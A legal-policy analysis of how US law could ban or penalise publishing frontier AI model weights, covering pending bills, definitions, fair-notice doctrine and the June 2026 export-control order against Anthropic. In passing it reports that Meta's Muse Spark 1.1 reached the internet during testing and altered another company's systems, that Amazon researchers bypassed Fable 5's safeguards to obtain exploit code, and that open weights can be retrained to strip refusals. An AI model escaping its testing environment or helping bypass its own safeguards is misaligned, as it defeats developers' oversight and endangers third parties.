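# Domestic criminal and civil penalties for publishing frontier model weights

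## What a ban on publishing weights is, and where the law stands

A ban on publishing model weights forbids the developer of an AI model from putting the model's weights where anyone can download them, either outright or until an official gives permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which takes a great deal of computing power. Anyone who has the weights, a short program and enough hardware can run the model.

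Most of the leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Customers send in questions and get back answers, and the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights uploads the files, usually to a repository such as Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025 according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*. Anyone can then run the model privately and retrain it, including to remove its refusals. People often call this "open source", but the exact term is "open-weight release", since many developers hold back the training data and much of the code. A developer can attach licence terms to the files but can seldom enforce them. For example, Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but users in China allegedly used them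 for military purposes.

Once model weights are published, anyone who downloads them can keep copying them, and fining or jailing the publisher cannot remove those copies. A ban therefore has to prevent the upload, either by blocking it or by deterring the publisher.

### Five legal tools

Firm A, a hypothetical US company with 300 staff and 2 billion dollars in yearly revenue, is about to publish the weights of its best model. A government that wants to stop Firm A, or penalise it for going ahead, can use a release licence, an injunction, a civil fine, a damages claim or a criminal charge.

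| Tool | Who starts it | What that party has to show | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release licence | Firm A applies and an agency decides | That the release meets the test in the statute | Binds before release, even if officials know nothing of the plan |
| Injunction | The Attorney General or an agency, before a judge | A likely breach of some law, and normally harm that money cannot repair | Hours or days, if officials hear of the upload in time |
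| Civil fine | The Attorney General or an agency, sometimes a state attorney general | A breach, on the balance of probabilities | Months to years after release |
| Damages | A person who has suffered harm | A breach of duty, a loss, and a causal link between them | Years after the harm |
| Criminal charge | A public prosecutor | Every element of the offence, including the mental element, beyond reasonable doubt | Months to years, though an arrest can come sooner |

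A licence requirement puts the burden on Firm A, which must wait for an answer before publishing. The other four require somebody else to act and prove something. An injunction can still prevent the release, but only if the government learns of it beforehand, and a handful of employees can upload the weights without telling anyone. Fines, damages and prosecution come after the release, so they can prevent it only by deterrence. Of these three, damages are probably the weakest deterrent for a release like this one, because the injured person will usually have to trace the harm back to Firm A through whoever misused the model.

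The tools also depend on each other. A licence rule needs a penalty to enforce it. A judge asked for an injunction will want to know which law Firm A is about to break, so if no statute makes the release unlawful, the government may have no legal basis for its request.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to a release licence. It would require anyone deploying an advanced AI system, including by open-source release, to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over materials on request. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose system did badly in the tests could still publish it.

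The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a particular model's deployment after finding that the deployment presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The order would bind the company as soon as officials served it. The Attorney General could then seek an injunction, without having to show irreparable harm, and a civil penalty of up to 10 million dollars per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully broke the order would risk up to 10 years in prison. The bill creates no new damages claim against developers.

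### What is law and what is only proposed

As of December 2026, no federal or state statute specifically forbids open-weight releases. Prosecutors could charge an employee who leaked their employer's weights with stealing trade secrets. Export-control law can apply to some transfers of technology, and the government relied on it for its June 2026 order to the developer Anthropic. But Congress wrote neither body of law to stop a company from releasing its own model to the public. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable framework specific to open-weight models, and Congress has not passed one since.

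The states have legislated more, but their laws concern disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state frontier-AI laws require safety frameworks and a transparency report at deployment. Illinois legislators have also passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

Press coverage tends to blur the differences between proposals at different stages. A bill has a sponsor who has introduced it in one chamber, and it binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). A discussion draft is an earlier stage, in which backers circulate the full text for comment before introducing it, as the research group LawAI explains of one such draft. Some of the proposals of late 2026 have not reached that stage.

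The sequence begins with a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. Many of the more than 330 comments strongly supported openness, according to Meyer and Tsang in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. NTIA considered three policies: restrict the weights, monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It recommended monitoring because of a lack of evidence about marginal risk, meaning the danger that publication adds to what closed models and other technology already pose. It also left open the option to restrict certain future classes of weights if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

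NTIA's recommendation is now dated because it concerned the systems available in mid-2024, which were smaller than the models the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act cover. Meyer and Tsang noted that as of April 2024, no publicly known model had used more than 5×10²⁵ operations in training. Both bills start at 10²⁶, twice as much.

The main events since then:

- 30 July 2024: NTIA (2024) issues its recommendation to monitor and not to restrict.
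- August and September 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill with shutdown and safeguard duties that an open-weight developer would have struggled to meet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's executive order.
- 29 September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill. It has not become law.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release.
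- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would also override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee. On the same day two other House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
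- Early September 2026: a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models moves forward, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).
- 11 September 2026: Reuters reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had published no text.
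- 16 October 2026: Politico publishes a discussion draft that Anthropic has been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.
- 19 November 2026: three House members release an outline of a SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties and an emergency stop power, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

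The only existing federal review exempts US open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), citing unnamed sources in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that under the framework officials showed to AI companies in August 2026, only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing. Outsiders cannot check the wording because the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

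Oddly, the exemption means the government would ask to test a Firm A model that is good enough at hacking if the firm kept the weights private, but not if it published them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against this using the case of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During security testing, the model got onto the internet through a contractor's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should lighten the testing. He also regards the review as voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. That threat is much weaker for a developer that the government never asks to take part.

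### What the leading bill would mean for Firm A

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, is the fullest text now before Congress, and Firm A could probably still publish its weights if it passed. The bill treats making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, and it lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new risk assessment. Firm A would not need anyone's permission, but if its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, it would have to post a report on its website before or with the release. The report would cover, among other things, any catastrophic-risk assessments the company had made. The penalty for failing to post it would be up to $1 million per violation, again with each day counting separately.

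Heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above 50 million dollars and has spent at least 1 billion on AI development. Firm A far exceeds the revenue threshold and, having built a frontier model, may well meet the spending one. It would then have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer has revenue above 5 billion dollars and AI spending of at least 10 billion, and must submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. At 2 billion dollars a year, Firm A would pass the revenue threshold over three years, but the spending threshold equals five years of its revenue. Unless it had very generous investor funding, Firm A would fall outside the strictest tier, even though its model might be as dangerous as any in that tier.

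The emergency power has no such size test. It would apply to Firm A regardless of its finances, provided the Secretary could make the finding of imminent catastrophic risk in time. The bill would also make this power the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. The government would therefore have a clear way to stop some releases, but it could not use improvised methods, such as export controls, when the justification was an imminent catastrophe.

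### The main camps

Neither of the two bills would forbid all open-weight releases, and few people in the debate ask for that. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association have campaigned against restrictions on open models, which supporters value because they let small firms compete and adapt AI to their own needs. Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which developers open up a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. MacCarthy calls a general ban a terrible idea but would outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory assessment. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, doubts that a ban could work, because published weights spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding Americans would go without. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if officials apply them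 at the right chokepoints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, and so thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections from the start.

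## Defining the prohibited release

A publication ban must define which models, acts and people it covers, and which exceptions it allows. Congress now faces those choices in several bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier bills as of early December 2026: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models.

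### Which models

Legislators have mostly identified powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can calculate this figure without testing the model. The EU's AI Act classes models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, as Meyer and Tsang explain. US state frontier-AI laws start at 10²⁶, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted them. Someone drafting a ban would probably start from one of these thresholds, though neither triggers a ban itself.

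Suppose Firm A's model has 60 billion active parameters (the weights that take part in processing any one piece of text) and Firm A trained it on 40 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six. For each token, every active parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. That gives:

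6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

Firm A's training compute is 44% above the EU threshold and about a seventh of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It could train the same model on nearly seven times as much text and stay under the American threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Firm A would need to use roughly 8.6 × 10²⁵ more operations on these to cross the threshold.

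Distillation is a bigger problem for compute thresholds. A developer has a large "teacher" model write text or answers, then trains a small "student" model to reproduce them. Training a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above both thresholds. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even if the law added the compute the teacher used to write that text (about two operations per parameter per token, so 8 × 10²⁴), the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴, still below both thresholds. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it can be much stronger than its compute figure suggests.

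The July text does not mention the teacher's original training, but a drafter could count that compute too, which would put the student well over 10²⁶. However, so much internet text now comes from AI models that almost every new model has some "teacher" in its training data, and a small developer who buys another company's outputs may not know how much compute was used to train the model that produced them. Counting the teacher only when the same company or an affiliate owns it would be workable, though it would miss students of other companies' models.

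Compute thresholds also go out of date, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability as training methods improve. A fixed threshold therefore lets more dangerous models through each year. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives directs officials to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the thresholds, yet allows them only to raise the numbers. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the aim as reaching the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, which could well require a lower number. Still, a decent argument for the one-way rule when penalties are involved is that Congress, not an agency, should decide to expose more people to punishment. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, by contrast, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only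 if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

A ban based on **tested capability** would be closer to what people worry about. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute on disclosure by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), lists four kinds of dangerous capability: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical systems; serious crimes committed with little human involvement; and evading human control. A ban could use this list, but someone would have to test for these capabilities, and the results can change. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it later with better tools, or after a third party has fine-tuned it. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers share no standard for these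 judgements, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Unless the law requires testing, a capability-based ban also gives developers a reason not to test.

Anthropic's draft bill would restrict releases based on expected harm. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the government could block a launch if it found a risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. To apply that test, the government would have to forecast what unknown people will do with the weights.

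Combining tests can make a definition miss models it should cover. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered models that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking, but only if they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A specialised biology model could therefore be excluded because it was small.

**Revenue and spending** thresholds are easy to check and exempt small firms. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set its threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, Roll Call reported. Ball's threshold is $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months. These tests make sense for duties that cost money, such as audits, but little sense for a ban, because the same weights do the same damage no matter who uploads them.

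Under **official designation**, a named official decides model by model which releases to prohibit. The SAFE AI draft would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer who receives an order naming its model can hardly claim not to know the rule. But officials can designate only models they have heard of, and the government could use such a loosely defined power to punish a company it dislikes.

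Of these tests, capability measures the danger most directly, but it is also the slowest to apply and the easiest to dispute. A sensible ban would therefore probably use compute to decide which models need capability testing, and the results to decide which ones are illegal to publish.

### Which acts

The current bills regulate "deployment", which is too broad a term for a publication ban. It includes selling access to a closed model, which nobody proposes to ban outright. Ball's statute has a more useful term, "open-weights release", which means making a model's parameters available for download. It lists hosted access and installation on users' devices separately. Installation on devices is hard to classify because a skilled user may be able to extract the weights from a phone.

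Sharing weights with selected partners is harder to classify. If a developer sends its weights to a few companies through a private link, Ball's wording arguably covers it because the companies can download the file, even though the public can't. The July FRONTIER text exempts sharing for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating a model. Sharing with an outside tester would therefore be exempt, but sharing with a hospital that wanted to run the model on its own machines would count as deployment. The U.S. Senate testing bill covers any release "outside the custody of the developer". Many developers rent their servers, so an upload to a cloud provider could count as a release under a careless reading of "custody".

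A ban could exempt private sharing if the recipients were few, identified and bound to keep the weights secure, though each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. A limit on the number of recipients would also need a rule against nominally private groups that anyone can join.

The drafter also has to specify how much of a model someone must publish for it to count as a release. The July FRONTIER text defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter. Under a literal reading, a researcher who printed one number from a frontier model in a paper would have released a model weight. The bill does not penalize that act alone, but anyone copying the definition into a criminal statute should change it to a set of weights sufficient to run the model. The definition should also cover files that let someone rebuild the set, because otherwise a firm could avoid the prohibition by publishing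 the weights in halves.

### Fine-tunes, mirrors and hosts

Open-weight models spread through people who had no part in making them. Some retrain the model and publish the result. Others post exact copies, known as mirrors. Repositories store both the retrained models and the mirrors.

Under Ball's statute, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. This is harmless there, because the statute's safety-framework duties apply only above the $1 billion spending line. In a ban with no such line, it would make a developer of a student who retrained a model over a weekend. The compute count in the July FRONTIER text has a similar effect: it includes the original training run, so a light fine-tune of a model above 10²⁶ operations is itself a model above 10²⁶. Leaving fine-tunes out would be worse, since Firm A could make a trivial change and publish the "new" model.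 A fair rule might cover a fine-tune if the original was covered and had never been lawfully public. (Who pays for harm from later fine-tunes is a matter for liability law.)

Mirrors, or copies hosted elsewhere, matter most in the first hours after a release. If Firm A uploads its weights by mistake and quickly takes them down, a few early copies determine whether the release is permanent. After a month with thousands of copies in circulation, prosecuting one more person for sharing the file achieves very little. The Senate testing bill would reach only acts by a "developer", but it defines that word to include a person who "owns" an advanced system, and a prosecutor could try to argue that someone with a downloaded copy owns one. A ban that covered only the company behind a model would not reach a thief or disgruntled employee who published it. The offence should therefore apply to whoever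 first makes the weights public, with a separate and narrower rule for later copies.

Repositories such as Hugging Face cannot assess the training compute or hacking capability of every file that users upload. They can compare new files with a digital fingerprint of a banned one, though changing a single weight defeats an exact match. Copyright law's notice-and-takedown system is a workable precedent. Under it, a host generally avoids damages if it promptly removes a file after receiving a proper complaint. Hosts would need a similar rule because the federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts does not apply to federal crimes. Notice and takedown would not work on peer-to-peer networks, which have no central host. People who download a file there also send pieces of it to others by default, so a ban on "sharing" would make most downloaders distributors.

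A ban on publishing weights should probably cover universities. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that an approval scheme has to include academic as well as commercial models if it is to screen every powerful one. Few university groups can afford 10²⁵ operations, so a compute threshold would already exempt nearly all of them, and a blanket exemption would encourage companies to publish weights through a cooperating university laboratory. An exception for papers, training code and controlled sharing among researchers would protect most academic work.

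### Vague terms and fair notice

The US Constitution's due process clauses require a penal law to give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids. Under *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the law must also give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A court can refuse to apply a law that fails either requirement, or strike it down. Vague terms put a weights ban at particular risk because even a careful company can guess wrong and lose everything it invested in a model, or may withhold a model that the law allows.

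In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, and more in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. It also said that requiring knowledge or intent can help save an unclear law. The Court is strictest when a law may restrict speech. A phrase such as "serious risk to public safety" might therefore be precise enough for a civil fine but too vague for a statute that imposes prison terms.

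Risk-based wording could be challenged under *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The government could reasonably reply that the Court also accepted that laws can apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Firm A's upload is a real act, but its risk depends on what thousands of strangers might do later. It is hard to predict whether a court would compare this to judging an imagined crime or to judging a defendant's actual conduct.

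The July FRONTIER text is carefully drafted, but its definition of catastrophic risk can plausibly be read either way on whether help from another AI model counts as publicly available. One part of the definition covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available". Another excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model. If a Chinese open-weight model already gave the same help as Firm A's model, Firm A would argue that the help is publicly available, and a prosecutor would answer that other AI models do not count.

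Agencies can settle some of these doubts by regulation. The July text gives officials 180 days to write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial, but such definitions can take much longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still have no settled definition of a reportable incident.

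Publishing a clear statute normally gives Firm A the notice due process requires, without a personal warning, and ignorance of the statute is normally no defence. But the government cannot change its reading of the law afterwards and punish conduct that looked lawful at the time. The Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters for that reason in *FCC v. Fox* (2012). The Constitution separately forbids Congress from criminalizing past uploads, though a new law could probably require a publisher to stop offering the file.

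Fair notice is harder to give to people who did not train the model. The developer knows how much compute it used, but a hobbyist looking at a file in a repository may have no way to find out. An official public list naming each banned model, with fingerprints of the known files, would largely fix this.

### Two sample definitions

A broad ban might read: "No person may share the weights of an advanced AI model, or of any model derived from one, if the model could pose a serious risk to public safety." A narrow one might read: "No company with yearly revenue above $500 million may post for public download the complete weights of a model it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations."

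Suppose Firm A publishes its model. A university group then fine-tunes it on biology papers and sends the result to two partner laboratories, while a hobbyist reposts Firm A's original file on a personal website.

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Probably covered, if a court finds the model "advanced" and the risk "serious" | Not covered: enough revenue, but only a seventh of the compute |
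| University group | Covered if its version is risky enough, even though it shared the file privately | Not covered: not a company, and nothing posted publicly |
| Hobbyist | Covered if Firm A is, with no practical way to know | Not covered: did not train the model |

The broad version would expose the hobbyist to punishment based on a technical judgement that even Firm A might get wrong. The narrow version makes it very clear what is prohibited, but it would stop none of the three. It would also miss an employee who leaked a model far above 10²⁶.

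A better definition would forbid being the first to publish a working set of weights for a model that was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and failed a specified capability test. It would not restrict private research sharing, and would apply to mirrors and hosts only if they kept a listed file online after official notice. Firm A would be covered if its model failed the test, the university group would not be covered, and the hobbyist would have a chance to take the file down. The main weakness is that officials would have to test the model before Firm A uploaded it.

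## Using existing export-control law

The US Commerce Department already licenses transfers of sensitive technology. In June 2026, a single letter it sent under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean 2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. If those regulations covered open-weight releases, the government could stop Firm A without a new statute. They probably don't now, because they exclude published material, but Commerce could change that exclusion itself.

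### From a shipment to an upload

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States and all items of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from listed exclusions. That includes Firm A's weights while they are on the firm's servers. But Firm A needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for the particular item, destination, recipient or use. Many of those requirements depend on the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item an entry number but has no specific entry for model weights. Unlisted items are classed as EAR99, which exporters can send freely to most countries but not to embargoed ones.

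The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file to Toronto counts. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in a San Francisco office counts as an export to China, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* defines "release" as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging technology or source code with them orally or in writing. Giving someone a password that unlocks the material requires the same permission as sending it.

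The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can't easily read. Weights resemble object code in that respect, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) regards them as the technology itself and the clearest fit for export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The classification matters less for a public upload, because sending even object code out of the country is an export.

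A public upload, unlike an email to one recipient, is an export to every country, since people in Beijing, Moscow and Tehran can start downloading within minutes. A licence requirement for just one country would therefore work as a publication ban, because Firm A has no reliable way to block downloads from that country alone. Even EAR99 status would be a problem, because residents of embargoed countries can download too. Without some exclusion, American programmers who post free software would routinely break export law.

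Firm A could argue that it transmits nothing, since it only makes a file available and each downloader starts the transfer. Section 734.17 of the regulations rules out this argument for certain encryption software by counting an offer of the software for transfer abroad as an export. The general definition of an export has no such wording, but a court would probably still hold Firm A responsible because worldwide downloading is the purpose of an open-weight release.

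### Does the published exclusion protect the first upload?

Under § 734.7, the export regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026). The section's examples include libraries, open conferences and posting on public websites. Someone who reposts Firm A's model a month after its release is therefore not exporting anything that Commerce controls. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects Firm A when it first publishes the model.

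The government would start with the words "has been made". Just before the upload, the weights are secret and subject to the regulations. The upload sends them abroad, and the government would argue that a company should not be able to make an export legal by sending it to as many people as possible. The section also specifically protects some transfers before publication, such as sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors or a conference's organisers, which would hardly be necessary if an intention to publish were always enough.

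Firm A could answer with the order of events. It uploads the weights to a server in the United States, which sends nothing abroad. The repository makes the page public, and only then can a foreign user download the file. By the time anything crosses a border, the weights are already available to the public and the regulations no longer apply. (The argument is weaker if the server is abroad, or if the repository copies files to foreign servers before it opens the page.)

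Section 734.7 also has two exceptions that help Firm A. Some published encryption software remains subject to the regulations, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm. Commerce would have had less reason to write these exceptions if it could already control any first posting. They would still be useful against reposting, so this argument isn't conclusive.

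Older official guidance is similar. In questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), officials told researchers that they needed no licence for results they planned to publish, or to send a paper to a foreign journal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the current rule on fundamental research exempts software from export controls if it results from such research and "is intended to be published". Under the 2001 guidance, however, the answer would change if an employer restricted publication. A university laboratory could rely on the fundamental research rule more easily than Firm A, which developed its model as a trade secret.

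Firm A has the better argument overall. American companies have published weights for years on the understanding that they needed no export licence, and a prosecutor who suddenly took the opposite view would face the fair-notice problem that defeated the government in *FCC v. Fox*.

However, Firm A could lose the exclusion through its own licence terms. The exclusion applies only if the public is free to redistribute the material. A licence that bans harmful uses might still qualify, but a click-through agreement that forbids users to share the file probably would not. An open-weight developer that tries to keep some control over distribution may therefore be more likely to fall under export controls than one that releases the weights without conditions.

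### The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce has put model weights on the control list once. On 13 January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted exports of advanced chips but also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the entry exempted models whose weights were public, so most open-source development stayed outside the controls. Firm A's model, trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, would not have been covered even if the firm had kept the weights private.

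The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Harvard Law Review essay cites the department's press release, but Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, almost four months earlier. Officials objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

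The only list-based control on model weights exempted published weights, so companies could have escaped it by publishing them. A drafter who wanted to stop open-weight releases could reuse the control's compute threshold but would have to reverse the exemption.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic did not publish the weights of either.

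Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic described the finding as narrow and minor.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction explicitly included deemed exports. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for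 disobedience, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

This was an "is informed" letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or activity. The letter can be sent privately and takes effect immediately. BIS has fairly often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security, a letter covering every foreign person was new.

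Lutnick cited two authorities. Section 744.22 of the regulations restricts exports for military-intelligence uses and users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code concerns interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

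The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says that to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, both models were offline worldwide by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

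Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. The company also tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the code for exploiting the single vulnerability. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

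On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

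On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his statement that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic restored public access the next day. It promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), and computing power for testing and research.

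The government can act quickly, since no court or agency hearing preceded the shutdown, but its letter came three days after the release. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could have made thousands of copies before Lutnick's letter arrived.

### Was the order lawful?

Critics doubted that the order concerned an export. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology was not a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing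 law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, so access eventually gives them much of the technology. The essay counters that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This seems a good answer for hosted models, but it would not help Firm A, which would be giving foreign users the weights themselves.

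The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but could not download it. Firm A would have a much stronger claim to the exclusion, so the government would have trouble showing that the exported item was still subject to the regulations. In Anthropic's case, the government instead had trouble showing that there had been an export.

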